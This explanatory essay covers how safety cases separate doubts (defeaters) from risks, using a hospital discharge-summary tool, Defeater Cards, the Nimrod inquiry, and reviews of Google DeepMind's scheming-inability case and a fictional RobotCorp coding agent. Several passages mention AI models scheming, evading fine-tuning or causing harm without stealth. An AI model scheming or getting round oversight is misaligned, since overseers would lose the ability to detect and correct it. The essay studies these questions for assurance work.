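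They also ask whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable. In the three-layer layout it does, because the top claim needs every claim below it to be true. The principle of equivalence would let the hospital accept more omissions on its children's wards in exchange for fewer on adult wards, as long as the total did not rise. But this would put children at greater risk to make adults safer, so the layout's stricter rule is the better default for serious harm.

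Doubts about the parts of a safety case accumulate. Barrett and colleagues calculated that, for a seven-part fragment of the cyber case, a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They doubt that developers can be that confident in claims about the future, and a full case has far more than seven parts. The calculation assumes that the argument needs every part and that the parts are independent. Several different arguments for the same claim could lower the confidence needed in each part.

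### Three places for a doubt

The doubt about the single ward could enter the discharge-summary case in three ways.

| Place | What a reader would find |
|---|---|
| A separate confidence argument | A marker on the line between the claim and the 3,000 summaries, which refers to another argument about whether one ward was enough |
| A defeater in the same diagram | A shape attached to that step with the words "The test covered only one ward" |
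| A justification inside the step | A note giving the developer's reason for thinking one ward is enough, such as "Notes on other wards are equally short" |

Hawkins and colleagues proposed the separate confidence argument in 2011, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group calls their safety argument a risk argument and adds a conformance argument, which shows that the system meets a standard or regulation. Conformance is often necessary but never enough to show that the system is safe. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* keeps the risk and confidence arguments for automated vehicles but splits the conformance argument into one part for standards and another for the law.

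"Assurance claim points" connect the confidence argument to the risk argument. In GSN, each is a small black rectangle on a line. It marks the author's assertion that the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one, that a piece of context is appropriate, or that the evidence supports the claim. In the confidence argument, the author gives reasons to believe each assertion, lists the remaining weaknesses and explains why they are tolerable.

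The main reason for separation is that mixed arguments grow too large. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that if authors include anything that might be relevant to safety, the argument becomes long and rambling, and readers overlook its gaps.

On the other hand, a reader who sees only the risk argument may think it is stronger than it is. Apart from a small black rectangle, the 3,000 summaries look the same in the diagram whether they came from one ward or twelve. The rectangle is optional, because the guidance lets authors choose which assertions need a confidence argument. It recommends the assertions that are most critical or hardest to justify, but an author who has overlooked a weakness will not know to mark it.

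The guidance's own example, an insulin pump, shows that a risk can be recorded in the confidence argument instead of the risk argument. One entry in the confidence argument is that a patient might modify the pump, so that it no longer matches the design document. Part of the answer is that the pump has built-in checks that would probably detect tampering. But tampering could also badly hurt the patient, and the checks are a safeguard against that. Tampering is therefore a risk by subject matter, but someone who read only the risk argument would miss it.

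Drawing the defeater in the same diagram avoids this problem, because the doubt appears next to whatever it threatens. Assurance 2.0 draws defeaters as red ovals, and GSN now has a "dialectic" extension for the same purpose. The Object Management Group, which publishes technical standards for software, also allows counter-claims in its Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, a common format for GSN and CAE diagrams.

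The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group illustrates the GSN extension with the claim that a team has identified all threats to a system. The team held a structured brainstorm and recorded the results in a register. One counter-claim is that brainstorming is a poor method, and the reply is that recognised standards recommend it. Someone then identifies a threat that is not in the register. The team replies that this threat is unrealistic where the system will operate, and cites a description of that setting. Both objections fail, but a later reader can see that the second fails only because of the setting, and would hold if the system moved somewhere the threat was realistic.

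Recording defeaters in the diagram clutters it. The argument originally had three claims and two pieces of evidence, and it gains three more of each. The guidance suggests leaving settled disputes in the diagram, hiding them with software or moving them to a side argument, which brings back some of the separation. It also describes the practice as immature, with few public examples from real projects, so the case for its benefits rests more on reasoning than on experience.

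The third option comes from McGeorge and Glomsrud's *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024). They work for DNV, a Norwegian assurance company, and want shorter cases that specialists can write without learning advanced notation. Each step includes a justification, which GSN draws as an oval with the letter J. They argue that without one, the validity of the conclusion is undefined. If people have good grounds for confidence in the justification and each premise, confidence in the conclusion follows automatically, which "removes the need for a special 'confidence argument'".

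This has an advantage over the black rectangles because the author must give a reason at every step instead of choosing where to give one. It also suits the way McGeorge and Glomsrud divide a case into modules, each with a guarantee and the assumptions it depends on. The developer could guarantee an omission rate on the assumption that the hospital's notes are complete, and the hospital would show separately that they are. If the hospital changed its notes, it would have to re-examine that link but not the developer's whole argument.

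"Automatically" is too strong, however. As the seven-part example shows, good confidence in every step can leave only modest confidence in the conclusion. Some flaws may also be visible only when steps are compared. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises authors to check whether several lines of argument share the same underlying uncertainty, such as two tests that both relied on the tool's own medicine list. Each test could have a reasonable justification despite the shared weakness. A justification also gives reasons in favour of a step, so writing one doesn't prompt the author to record the reasons against it.

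The three options are compatible, and a sensible arrangement would use all of them. Every step needs a justification, preferably as a CAE side claim, because a side claim can have its own evidence. Open defeaters belong in the main diagram, where nobody can approve the case without seeing them. Once the developer has refuted a defeater, its record can move to a separate confidence argument, which can also hold any checks that concern the whole case.

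### Defeater Cards

A shape in a diagram has room for a sentence, which is too little to explain who raised a doubt, why, and what happened next. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a standard form for recording these details outside the diagram. The team reviewed 46 papers, including some on documenting AI models and software decisions. Two members coded the material independently and settled their differences, and the team turned the results into 16 criteria for good documentation. The card groups these criteria under six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how.

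The card discourages empty objections because the person filling it in has to explain how the failure would happen and what would follow. Gohar and colleagues complain that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work". They tried the card on two systems, a drone and a molecular program made of DNA, and released twelve more cards. They have not yet studied how other people use the cards, and they warn that a team could fill in many cards about trivial doubts to make a weak case look thorough.

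The drone card challenges the claim that the aircraft reliably detects others nearby when it flies beyond its operator's sight. The drone combines radar, cameras and radio signals from other aircraft. When these disagree, it may switch back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore". Four of the card's fields look as if they came from a risk record:

| Field | Purpose on the card | Entry for the drone | Counterpart in a risk record |
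|---|---|---|---|
| Source | How people discovered the defeater | Analysis of simulated trials, confirmed in real flights | None, although it sounds like the origin |
| Severity or potential impact | How much the defeater damages the argument | Late evasive manoeuvres in two of eight test flights | Hazard |
| Monitoring and mitigation | How the developer deals with the defeater | Limits that keep the camera from pointing too near the sun | Mitigation |
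| Residual risks | What remains afterwards | The drone may still miss another aircraft | Residual risk |

According to its instructions, the severity field should record how much a defeater damages the argument. Gohar and colleagues, who designed the form, instead used the field to describe a danger to aircraft from a drone that swerves too late. The molecular card follows the instructions more closely. Its defeater is that a DNA circuit, which should respond to the order in which signals arrive, drifts out of time in the laboratory. The severity is "high" because the circuit then fails to do its job. The card does not mention patients, although such circuits might one day deliver drugs.

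The drone card combines two entries. The first is a risk that the drone may fail to avoid another aircraft in some conditions. It belongs in the hazard log, with an owner and a statement of who could be hurt, which the card lacks. The second, under the card's "why" question, is a defeater. The safety argument assumes that several sensors are more reliable than one, but badly calibrated sensors can make the same mistake together, and combining them then amplifies the error. This problem would still be a defeater if no other aircraft ever came near the drone.

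## When doubts change the size of a risk

Investigating a doubt about a safety case can show that a danger is larger than the estimate in the risk record, or reveal a danger missing from the record. This changes the estimate that the hospital uses to decide whether the tool is safe enough, but not the danger itself. If the pharmacists have always missed four omissions in ten, patients were no safer before somebody questioned the figure of 90%.

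### Doubts that uncover hazards

The doubt about the single ward, like the objection about handwritten notes, could uncover a danger. If none of that ward's notes exceeded the tool's text limit, the test could not have shown that the tool cuts off long ones. A new test on wards with longer notes would repair the argument but also reveal the missing pages, so the developer would have to open a risk record and change the tool.

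Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, describe the problems a confirmed defeater can reveal. The argument may only lack an assumption, which the developer can add, or there may be a flaw in the argument or the system. They call a flaw in the system a hazard. Their software can save snapshots of the case before and after the repair, so a later reader can trace a change in the system to the doubt that prompted it.

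The same thing happened when outsiders reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers doubted that an AI would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. They looked for ways it could do so without such stealth and concluded that ordinary unreliability could be enough.

### From 5 omissions to 80

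The hospitals that share the tool send 50,000 summaries a year and expect five omissions to get past the pharmacists. That figure depends on two claims: that the tool omits a medicine from 1 summary in 1,000, and that pharmacists catch 90% of the omissions. Each claim now has a defeater. The later audit suggests that the tool's omission rate is 4 in 1,000, and a reviewer suspects that busy pharmacists catch only 60%.

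| Omissions that get through each year | Pharmacists catch 90% | Pharmacists catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Tool omits a medicine from 1 in 1,000 summaries | 50 × 0.1 = 5 | 50 × 0.4 = 20 |
| Tool omits a medicine from 4 in 1,000 summaries | 200 × 0.1 = 20 | 200 × 0.4 = 80 |

If either doubt is correct, pharmacists catch 60% of omissions instead of 90%. The catch rate falls by a third, but the share they miss rises from 10% to 40%, so four times as many omissions reach patients. Because 1 in 20 uncaught omissions causes serious harm, 20 uncaught omissions a year would mean one seriously harmed patient, twice what the top claim allows, and 80 would mean four, eight times the limit.

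The two doubts multiply each other's effect. Each adds 15 omissions a year on its own, so somebody who assessed them separately and added the increases would expect 35 a year instead of 80. Smaller doubts can combine in the same way. Ten omissions would get through if the pharmacists caught 80%, and ten would also get through if the tool's rate were 2 in 1,000. Ten is just within the limit, so a developer who checked each doubt separately could accept both, but together they would let 20 through.

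How much a doubt matters also depends on the other safeguards. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* argues that many of the defeaters in its coding agent example would be fatal to an argument that relied only on what the AI cannot do, but matter less in a case that also relies on controls. Likewise, if a tool omitted medicines from 4 summaries in 1,000 but the pharmacists caught 98% of the omissions, only four a year would get past them.

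Doubts can raise the expected harm before anyone resolves them. Suppose the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the tool's rate is 4 in 1,000 and a 30% chance that pharmacists catch only 60%. Otherwise, the earlier figures hold. The expected number of omissions is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 200, or 170. The expected share that pharmacists miss is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40%, or 19%. If the two doubts are independent, the hospitals should expect about 32 uncaught omissions a year, more than three times the limit of ten. These probabilities are guesses, but keeping the estimate at five until the investigation ends would also be a guess, because it assumes that both doubts are wrong.

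Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar calculation for systems whose developers claim that they contain no dangerous fault at all. A system without such a fault cannot fail dangerously, so:

P(failure) = P(failure if faulty) × (1 − confidence that it has no fault)

If people are 90% confident that a reactor's protection system has no dangerous fault, and a faulty one would fail 1 time in 100, the probability of failure is 1 in 1,000. Early nuclear regulators seem to have disregarded such confidence and required tests to show the 1 in 1,000 directly. By the rule of three, that takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, compared with 300 for 1 in 100. If a new doubt lowers confidence from 90% to 80%, the estimated probability of failure doubles, even though the system itself has not changed.

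### Doubts that nobody can settle

Some doubts survive every attempt to refute them. Engineers may design a system to withstand two faults and have good evidence that this is enough, but more than two could still occur. If they accept this residual doubt, Bloomfield and Rushby want them to weigh it like a hazard, by multiplying its likelihood by its consequences. The result puts it at one of three levels:

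- **Significant:** the doubt exceeds the threshold for concern on its own. The developer may not accept it and has to eliminate or mitigate it.
- **Minor:** the doubt is below the threshold, but many like it could exceed the threshold together. The developer has to keep track of the total.
- **Negligible:** even many doubts of this kind would stay below the threshold together.

For example, the pharmacy's records may lack medicines that patients get from clinics elsewhere, so a pharmacist who checks a draft against those records would not notice if one of these medicines were missing. Suppose the developer sees a 10% chance that this gap lets five more omissions through each year. The expected increase is half an omission a year. The hospitals had planned for five omissions a year and can tolerate ten, so under those original figures this doubt is minor, though ten like it would use up the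 whole margin.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar build-up in software. People review the warnings from automatic code checkers and may wrongly dismiss some. Each bug missed this way might cause trouble very rarely, but a large program can contain enough of them to cause trouble unacceptably often.

They also set an upper limit on the total doubt about a claim:

P(claim is false) ≤ P(gap in the reasoning) + P(misleading evidence) + P(faulty step)

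The claim can be false only if the reasoning has a gap, the evidence is poor, or a step is wrong. However, developers cannot simply accept every kind of doubt and add it to the risk that the claim is false. If they suspect that a step is wrong, and not just poorly justified, Bloomfield and Rushby tell them to investigate, because correcting it may change other steps nearby.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this procedure is awkward. Accepted doubts no longer count against an argument, so people become confident that a system has no faults by ignoring doubts that might expose some. The justification is that somebody has already judged the risk from those doubts to be insignificant. That judgement therefore has to be good, but Barrett and colleagues found no method in Assurance 2.0 for making it.

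The problem came up in the cyberattack case. Some doubt will always remain about whether the developer's monitoring would notice a new type of attack in time. Weighing that doubt requires estimating how much harm an unforeseeable attack would do before anyone detected it. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more, so that the argument depends less on predicting the attack. That seems right, though a developer would then need evidence of resilience against attacks that nobody has seen.

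### Which doubt to investigate first

A safety case may have dozens of open defeaters, and Assurance 2.0 requires developers to resolve all of them. Barrett and colleagues proposed a method in 2025 for choosing the order:

1. Start with defeaters that could break the logic of the argument, for example by challenging a reasoning step.
2. Next, take those that would require the widest changes to the system or the argument if they proved correct, because such changes can make other work obsolete.
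3. Rank the rest by a score.

The score combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

score = (probability + impact) / effort

Probability is the chance that investigation will sustain the defeater. Impact is the increase in confidence in the top claim if investigation refutes it. Effort is the team's estimate of the work involved. A team can also weight each number, for instance by giving effort the most weight if it is short of staff.

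Barrett and colleagues apply the score to two defeaters of the claim that a developer would take its AI offline within seven days of a new type of attack. The first is that past attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks, and the second is that managers under pressure may ignore the shutdown procedure. With invented figures, refuting the first would raise confidence in the claim from 0.17 to 0.25, and refuting the second would raise it to 0.20. The first scores 1.38 and the second 0.85, so the developer should begin with the unnoticed attacks.

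The two doubts about the discharge summaries could have these figures, if the rest of the case is left aside:

| | The tool omits medicines from 4 in 1,000 summaries | Pharmacists catch only 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the doubt is correct | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Confidence in the top claim now | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |
| Confidence if the developer refutes the doubt | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
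| Impact | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Effort | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Score | 1.43 | 1.70 |

The pharmacists' check scores higher because testing it takes so little work. The hospitals need only 100 summaries with medicines deliberately deleted, while the developer needs about 3,000 new summaries from many wards, checked against the pharmacy's records.

But the score applies only if the first two steps don't settle the order. The first step doesn't settle it here, because neither doubt challenges the logic. The top claim would follow if both claims were true. The second step puts the tool's omission rate first, even though its score is lower. If the tool omits too many medicines, the developer has to change it, and the new version may make different errors that pharmacists find easier or harder to spot. The hospitals might then have to test the pharmacists again. In practice, the hospitals could test their pharmacists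 while the developer collects summaries, since different people would do the work.

The score is also sensitive to small changes in its inputs. If the effort of testing the pharmacists were 0.3 instead of 0.2, their score would fall to 1.13 and the order would reverse. Barrett and colleagues advise teams to check how much the result depends on the weights, because in their own example impact was far smaller than probability and so hardly affected the result. Adding probability and impact is also a problem because probability is the chance that the doubt is correct, but the gain in confidence comes only if the doubt is wrong. In the discharge-summary example, the developer has only a 20% chance of getting the large gain of 0.49.

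More seriously, the score leaves out how many people could be hurt. Two doubts can have the same score even if one would raise serious harm to twice the limit and the other to a hundred times the limit, because either would make the top claim false. The method is a reasonable way to organise work on an argument, but a hospital that already uses the tool should look first at the doubts that could mean the most harm.

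Barrett and colleagues also assume that defeaters are independent, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic. One investigation may settle two doubts. For example, if the developer compares both the drafts and the final summaries with the pharmacy's records, it will learn how often the tool omits a medicine and how many of those omissions the pharmacists caught.

### Putting a number on confidence

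The prioritisation score needs a figure for confidence in the top claim, and Barrett and colleagues had trouble producing a useful one. They assigned illustrative probabilities of between 0.6 and 0.9 to the seven parts of the argument about taking the AI offline. Multiplying them gave a confidence of about 0.2. Adding up the doubts instead gave 1.5, which would mean a confidence of −0.5, so they rounded the confidence up to zero.

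Confidence falls even further in larger cases. In a calculation by Bloomfield and Rushby, each claim rests on three smaller claims and a side claim, and people are 99% confident in every item at the bottom. Confidence falls to 96% one level up, 85% two levels up, about 52% three levels up and under 8% four levels up, where the top claim rests on 256 bottom items. A developer who made a case more thorough by adding well-supported claims could therefore lower its score. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that smaller steps often deserve more confidence than one large leap, and they allow people to adjust the figures for this. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

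The starting probabilities are also hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues tried getting them from 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, set up as a panel of experts with 40 different specialities. The panel made forecasts in up to five rounds, seeing a summary of the earlier answers each time. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its probabilities matched the frequency of real outcomes better than the site's human forecasts did. The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters in the cyberattack case was correct. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The eighth, that a model might scheme to get around its fine-tuning, was 19%.

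Ten runs of the panel gave similar answers, which Barrett and colleagues count as an advantage over human experts. This consistency makes the figures reproducible, but copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right. The Metaculus questions had known answers, but nobody has a comparable record of which defeaters in AI safety cases turned out to be correct.

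Graydon and Holloway raised similar concerns in 2017 after examining proposed methods for expressing confidence as a number. Barrett and colleagues report that the two found that proponents usually illustrated the methods with examples and did not test them in experiments or against historical cases. Some methods gave implausible results. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. Bloomfield and Rushby expect their approach to avoid these problems because they apply numbers only to arguments they have already judged sound, but they say they still need to confirm this.

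Practitioners are also sceptical of numerical methods. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 of them for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* Thirteen viewed these methods negatively, five had no clear opinion and one was positive. Some doubted that a single number could capture the qualitative information in a case. Practitioners also saw confidence assessment as extra work for specialists. However, many used defeaters to guard against bias.

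Researchers are still looking for better ways to quantify confidence. Two works from 2026, *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* and *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use Subjective Logic, which replaces a single probability with separate amounts of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The second uses it to update confidence while a system is running. Separating these amounts would let the developer distinguish a pharmacists' check that nobody has tested from one with mixed test results, even if both would otherwise get a confidence of 0.5. It would not provide the evidence Graydon and Holloway asked for, that the numbers lead to good decisions.

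Barrett and colleagues agreed with Bloomfield and Rushby that the figures are useful for comparing versions of an argument but not for deciding whether a system is safe enough. That limit is sensible, and it means a risk record should not present "95% confident" as a measurement. The estimate of 80 omissions has a firmer basis because the hospitals can check both rates behind it by counting.

### Two ways to misfile an entry

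Doubts and risks affect each other so closely that people can easily confuse them. One error is to accept a doubt as if it were a risk. Suppose the hospital writes "pharmacists may catch fewer than 90% of omissions" in its hazard log, rates it low and assigns it an owner, who accepts it. Nobody knows the catch rate, so nobody knows what the owner has accepted, even though the entry looks like responsible risk management. A test with 100 summaries would almost certainly show whether the rate was as low as 60%. Assurance 2.0 makes this error more likely by calling an accepted defeater a "residual risk", because risk owners are used to accepting residual risks. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule that a significant doubt can never be residual helps only if someone has estimated the size of the doubt.

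The opposite error is to dismiss a hazard as if it were only a doubt. The developer might reply to the audit that its 1,000 summaries came from unusually busy wards, so it does not show that the overall rate is 4 in 1,000. If the developer is right, the audit is no longer a good reason to reject the claim. But four patients' summaries did lack a medicine, and the objection about sampling does not explain why. If everyone treats the matter as closed, nobody looks for the cause, and the tool keeps making the same mistake. The hospital should therefore open a risk record for the omissions, whatever the overall rate turns out to be.

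The drone's card in *Defeater Cards* shows how a label could encourage this second error. Gohar and colleagues give the defeater behind the late evasive manoeuvres the type "Evidence Validity", but they also propose a change to the drone. Someone who saw only the label might ask for more data and overlook that change.

Both errors let a developer close an entry without testing or repairing anything, so they may sometimes be deliberate. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which people omit, misclassify or selectively include defeaters to make a case look robust.

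### The argument for a single list

If entries are so easy to misfile, it may be better for a safety case to have a single list of threats. The list would record each threat's severity and likelihood, the response to it, and whatever remains afterwards. The *Defeater Cards* form already covers all of these. Nobody would have to decide whether a weak pharmacists' check is a danger or a doubt, and reviewers would not have to search two documents to discover that two entries together raise the number of omissions from 5 to 80. Patients would be no worse off, because the way a cause is classified does not affect how many omissions reach them.

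A single list is simpler, but it obscures the difference between doubts and hazards if every entry has the same fields. On a defeater card, likelihood is the chance that the doubt is correct, which separates theoretical concerns from probable weaknesses. For a hazard, it is how often the hazard occurs. The doubt about the pharmacists has a likelihood of 30% and the omission of a medicine 0.1%, but it would make no sense to rank the doubt as 300 times more likely. "Closed" would also have two meanings, because an accepted hazard still needs monitoring and a refuted doubt usually does not.

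A single list would not prevent the two errors either, because people could still accept a doubt without investigating it or dismiss a hazard without fixing it. A column marking each entry as a doubt or a hazard would at least show them whether to expect an investigation or a fix. The list could then keep both doubts next to the estimate of five omissions a year, so anyone relying on the estimate would see them.

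## What reviews of safety cases have found

Reviewers of safety cases have described the faults they found in enough detail for a reader to tell which were risks and which were defeaters, though they have not counted how often the two were misfiled. The most serious faults were in the safety case for an aircraft.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry, which published its report, *The Nimrod Review*, in 2009. According to Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), the fire started when leaking fuel met an exposed hot pipe.

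The Nimrod already had a safety case. The defence company BAE Systems had drawn it up with a team from the Ministry of Defence, and another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser. The inquiry called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. If no hazard had both labels, only 30% had a settled status.

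The leaking fuel and the exposed pipe were failings of the aircraft, and they would have endangered the crew no matter how well the safety case was written. The missing assessments were failings of the argument, because nobody can support a claim that an aircraft is acceptably safe while most of its known hazards are unresolved. An open hazard should therefore be recorded both as a risk ("fuel can reach a hot pipe") and as a defeater ("nobody has finished assessing the fuel hazard"). Completing the paperwork removes the defeater but does not change the risk.

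The inquiry also blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This assumption turned the safety case into a box-ticking exercise. The flying record is weak inductive support for safety. If each year counts as one trial, even 30 years without a fire of this kind would have been compatible, at 95% confidence, with an annual chance of fire of up to 9.5%. Relying on that record also means assuming that an old aircraft is as safe as it was when new.

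Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the Nimrod accident treated the technical cause separately from its criticism of the safety case. Its executive summary describes the best opportunity to prevent the accident as "tragically, lost". The aircraft was unsafe, and its safety argument was unsound in ways that helped to hide the danger.

### A taxonomy of real defeaters

Gohar cites the Nimrod report as evidence that defective safety cases have contributed to aviation accidents, and offers the 2025 taxonomy as a checklist for finding such defects sooner. The research team searched the literature from 2004 to 2024 for published safety arguments. Many papers contained part of a safety case but no defeaters, and even after adding its own work on small drones, the team had only six safety arguments from ten papers. Two researchers coded the defeaters independently, and the team refined the codes into seven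 categories.

The examples below are shortened from the taxonomy. The last column applies the subject-matter test to each example and is not part of the taxonomy.

| Category | Example | What the example concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | Two one-minute flights show that the battery will last for eight minutes | The reasoning |
| Evidence validity | The wind tests did not include turbulent wind | The evidence |
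| Requirements | The diagnostics do not cover the communications system | The system |
| Contextual | The battery comes loose during the flight | The system |
| Structural | A short circuit damages the transmitter, and there is no backup | The system |
| Adversarial | Somebody deliberately jams the radio link | The system |
| Uncertainty | Random turbulence makes the drone fail to avoid an obstacle | The system |

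All eight of Gohar's examples in the contextual, structural and adversarial categories describe something about the drone or its surroundings that could go wrong in flight. The requirements and uncertainty categories mix such problems with doubts about evidence. For instance, one requirements example is that the radio range is published with no indication of whether it allows for tall trees.

Gohar says that defeaters differ from the results of a fault tree analysis, which traces the events leading to a hazard, because defeaters target weaknesses in arguments. A battery that comes loose counts as a defeater here because the definition covers any "factors, conditions, or events" that weaken a safety claim, but an engineer would also put it in a fault tree. The remedies suggested for contextual defeaters, such as backup components, maintenance and training, are also the ones an engineer would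 choose for a hazard.

The taxonomy therefore does not separate risks from defeaters, although it could still help a reviewer find both. In the discharge-summary case, a pharmacist overlooking an omission would come under human error, a type of contextual defeater, and the test on a single ward would come under evidence validity. The reviewer would have to notice that only the pharmacist's oversight can hurt a patient.

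Ten papers are a small base for a general taxonomy, and Gohar acknowledges that the categories overlap. The term "real-world" could mislead, because the defeaters come from published papers and the team's own projects. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so nobody knows whether engineers in industry mix hazards and doubts to the same extent. The team has applied the taxonomy to a system that authorises drone flights but has left studies with other users for later.

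### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

The review of Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming produced a much purer set of defeaters. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They had little contact with the company beyond a clarification at the start and comments on a draft near the end.

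The reviewers' objection that the headline claim was broader than the argument is a defeater but not a risk, because it does not describe a way for the AI to hurt anyone. DeepMind could answer it by rewording the claim. Several other objections were similar. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. The company also had not explained whether "the AI model" included the tools and memory that people might connect to it, or whether "internal" use covered all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

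The reviewers looked for dangers in a separate step, by drawing up their own list of ways an AI used inside the company could lead to severe harm and comparing it with DeepMind's reasoning. This also helped them find defeaters. One of DeepMind's premises was that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers pointed to a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. The outage is a counterexample to the premise, although it is not a danger posed by DeepMind's model.

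They also asked how strongly the test results supported the claims, and found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's own tests but only weak support for the claim that it would lack the same abilities in use. The gap between the tests and use is an undercutting defeater, like the single ward. The reviewers did not publish numerical scores, because the probabilities behind them would have been too subjective. The two people who weighed the evidence thought the exercise had made them examine the evidence properly, but they did not find its outputs directly useful.

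The reviewers' vocabulary makes this separation less clear. DeepMind had identified some defeaters itself and left them unresolved. The reviewers assumed it had accepted these as "residual risks", and objected that it had neither estimated their size nor explained why they were acceptable. The objection is fair, but "residual doubts" would again have been the better term.

The reviewers judged the case by the rules of CAE and Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped to create. Some of their findings matter more than others, since a missing side claim breaks those rules but the reasoning may still be good. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything or had written it as research, and they applied the stricter standard that suits a real decision. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a sensible guard against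 a developer's optimism but makes a long list of objections more likely.

### RobotCorp's eighteen defeaters

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* explores what would happen if a customer tried to rely on DeepMind's safety case. The customer is an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants some of its software written by the AI coding agent whose unfinished safety case sets a limit of 1 in 10,000. A team of four played the company's safety experts and decision-makers for 12 weeks.

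DeepMind's case was of little use to RobotCorp. It assumed DeepMind's internal oversight, which a customer does not receive with the AI. RobotCorp also wanted to keep losses below $10 million, a hundredth of the threshold the outside reviewers had used for severe harm. A claim can therefore be well supported in one setting and give hardly any reassurance in another. The team responded by adding controls and having the company decide whether to invest in more controls and evidence, rather than whether to use the agent.

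The team collected 18 defeaters in one table. Eleven concern the inherited argument about what the AI cannot do, four concern RobotCorp's controls, and three concern the structure of the case. The last two entries are different in kind:

| Entry | The team's assessment | By subject matter |
|---|---|---|
| Continued use of the agent may change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee | High severity; more evidence or better arguments cannot solve it | A doubt about whether the list of risks is complete |
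| Employees may use the agent where the company forbids it, without anyone noticing | Moderate severity; mitigation can solve it, perhaps through monitoring | A risk |

The first entry challenges a side claim that the company has identified all the residual risks. No test before the agent is introduced could settle that doubt, but the team may be too pessimistic about evidence in general. RobotCorp could watch how its programmers work once they have the agent, and reconsider if they stop checking its code carefully. This would not refute the doubt in advance, though it would help the company notice a new danger sooner.

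Putting both entries in one table also makes the severity column hard to use. Elsewhere in the table, severity measures damage to the argument. For example, one defeater has high severity for the argument about what the AI cannot do but does not apply to the argument about controls. Readers can't use these ratings to tell which entry is more dangerous to a factory worker.

As in the DeepMind review, the team had analysed the routes to harm before it brainstormed defeaters, so the mixing happened when people wrote the results down. A later comparison with British guidance on threats from company insiders revealed further routes to harm that the safety case did not cover, but the team had no time to follow them up.

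RobotCorp is fictional, and nobody gathered evidence that its controls would work, so the trial is better evidence about how people record their concerns than about how safe such an agent would be. The person who devised the method also supported the team that tried it.

### What 112 studies leave out

Reviews of single cases cannot show which weaknesses are common. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature to look for common ones. Most of the team works at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They began with 1,235 papers from four digital libraries and 807 more found by following citations from nine starting papers. After screening, following further citations and scoring the remaining papers for quality, they had 112 studies available by August 2025.

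One of their categories is the "risk-based" argument, which has two forms. In a threshold-based argument, the developer estimates the risk and shows that it is below a limit. In a guideline-based argument, the developer shows that the system follows a safety framework, and adds that no system following the framework poses an unacceptable risk. Lee and colleagues found risk-based arguments stated explicitly in 17 studies and inferred them in six more, together about a fifth of the total.

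Both forms use "risk" in its conventional sense. The guideline-based form depends heavily on its second premise, because conforming to the guidelines is never enough on its own to show that a system is safe.

The classification has no separate category for risks or defeaters, so the review cannot show how often the 112 studies confuse them. It also shows two gaps that make risks and defeaters harder to handle.

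The first gap is that authors often don't state their criterion for acceptable safety. They may claim that an AI system is "no worse than" an existing one without saying how safe the existing system is or how large a difference would matter. The GPT-5 system card had the same weakness. Without a stated criterion, developers can list dangers but can't tell which would make the claim false.

The second gap concerns what happens once a system is in use. At most 11 of the 112 studies (10%) link their claims to monitoring and to decisions that would follow from it. Lee and colleagues list 17 that explicitly use data from real operation, but a log of past performance does not help much unless somebody has decided which result would reopen the safety case. This gap is more worrying than the first for accepted risks. If the hospital's pharmacists became busier and missed more omissions, a safety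 case without monitoring would look the same as before.

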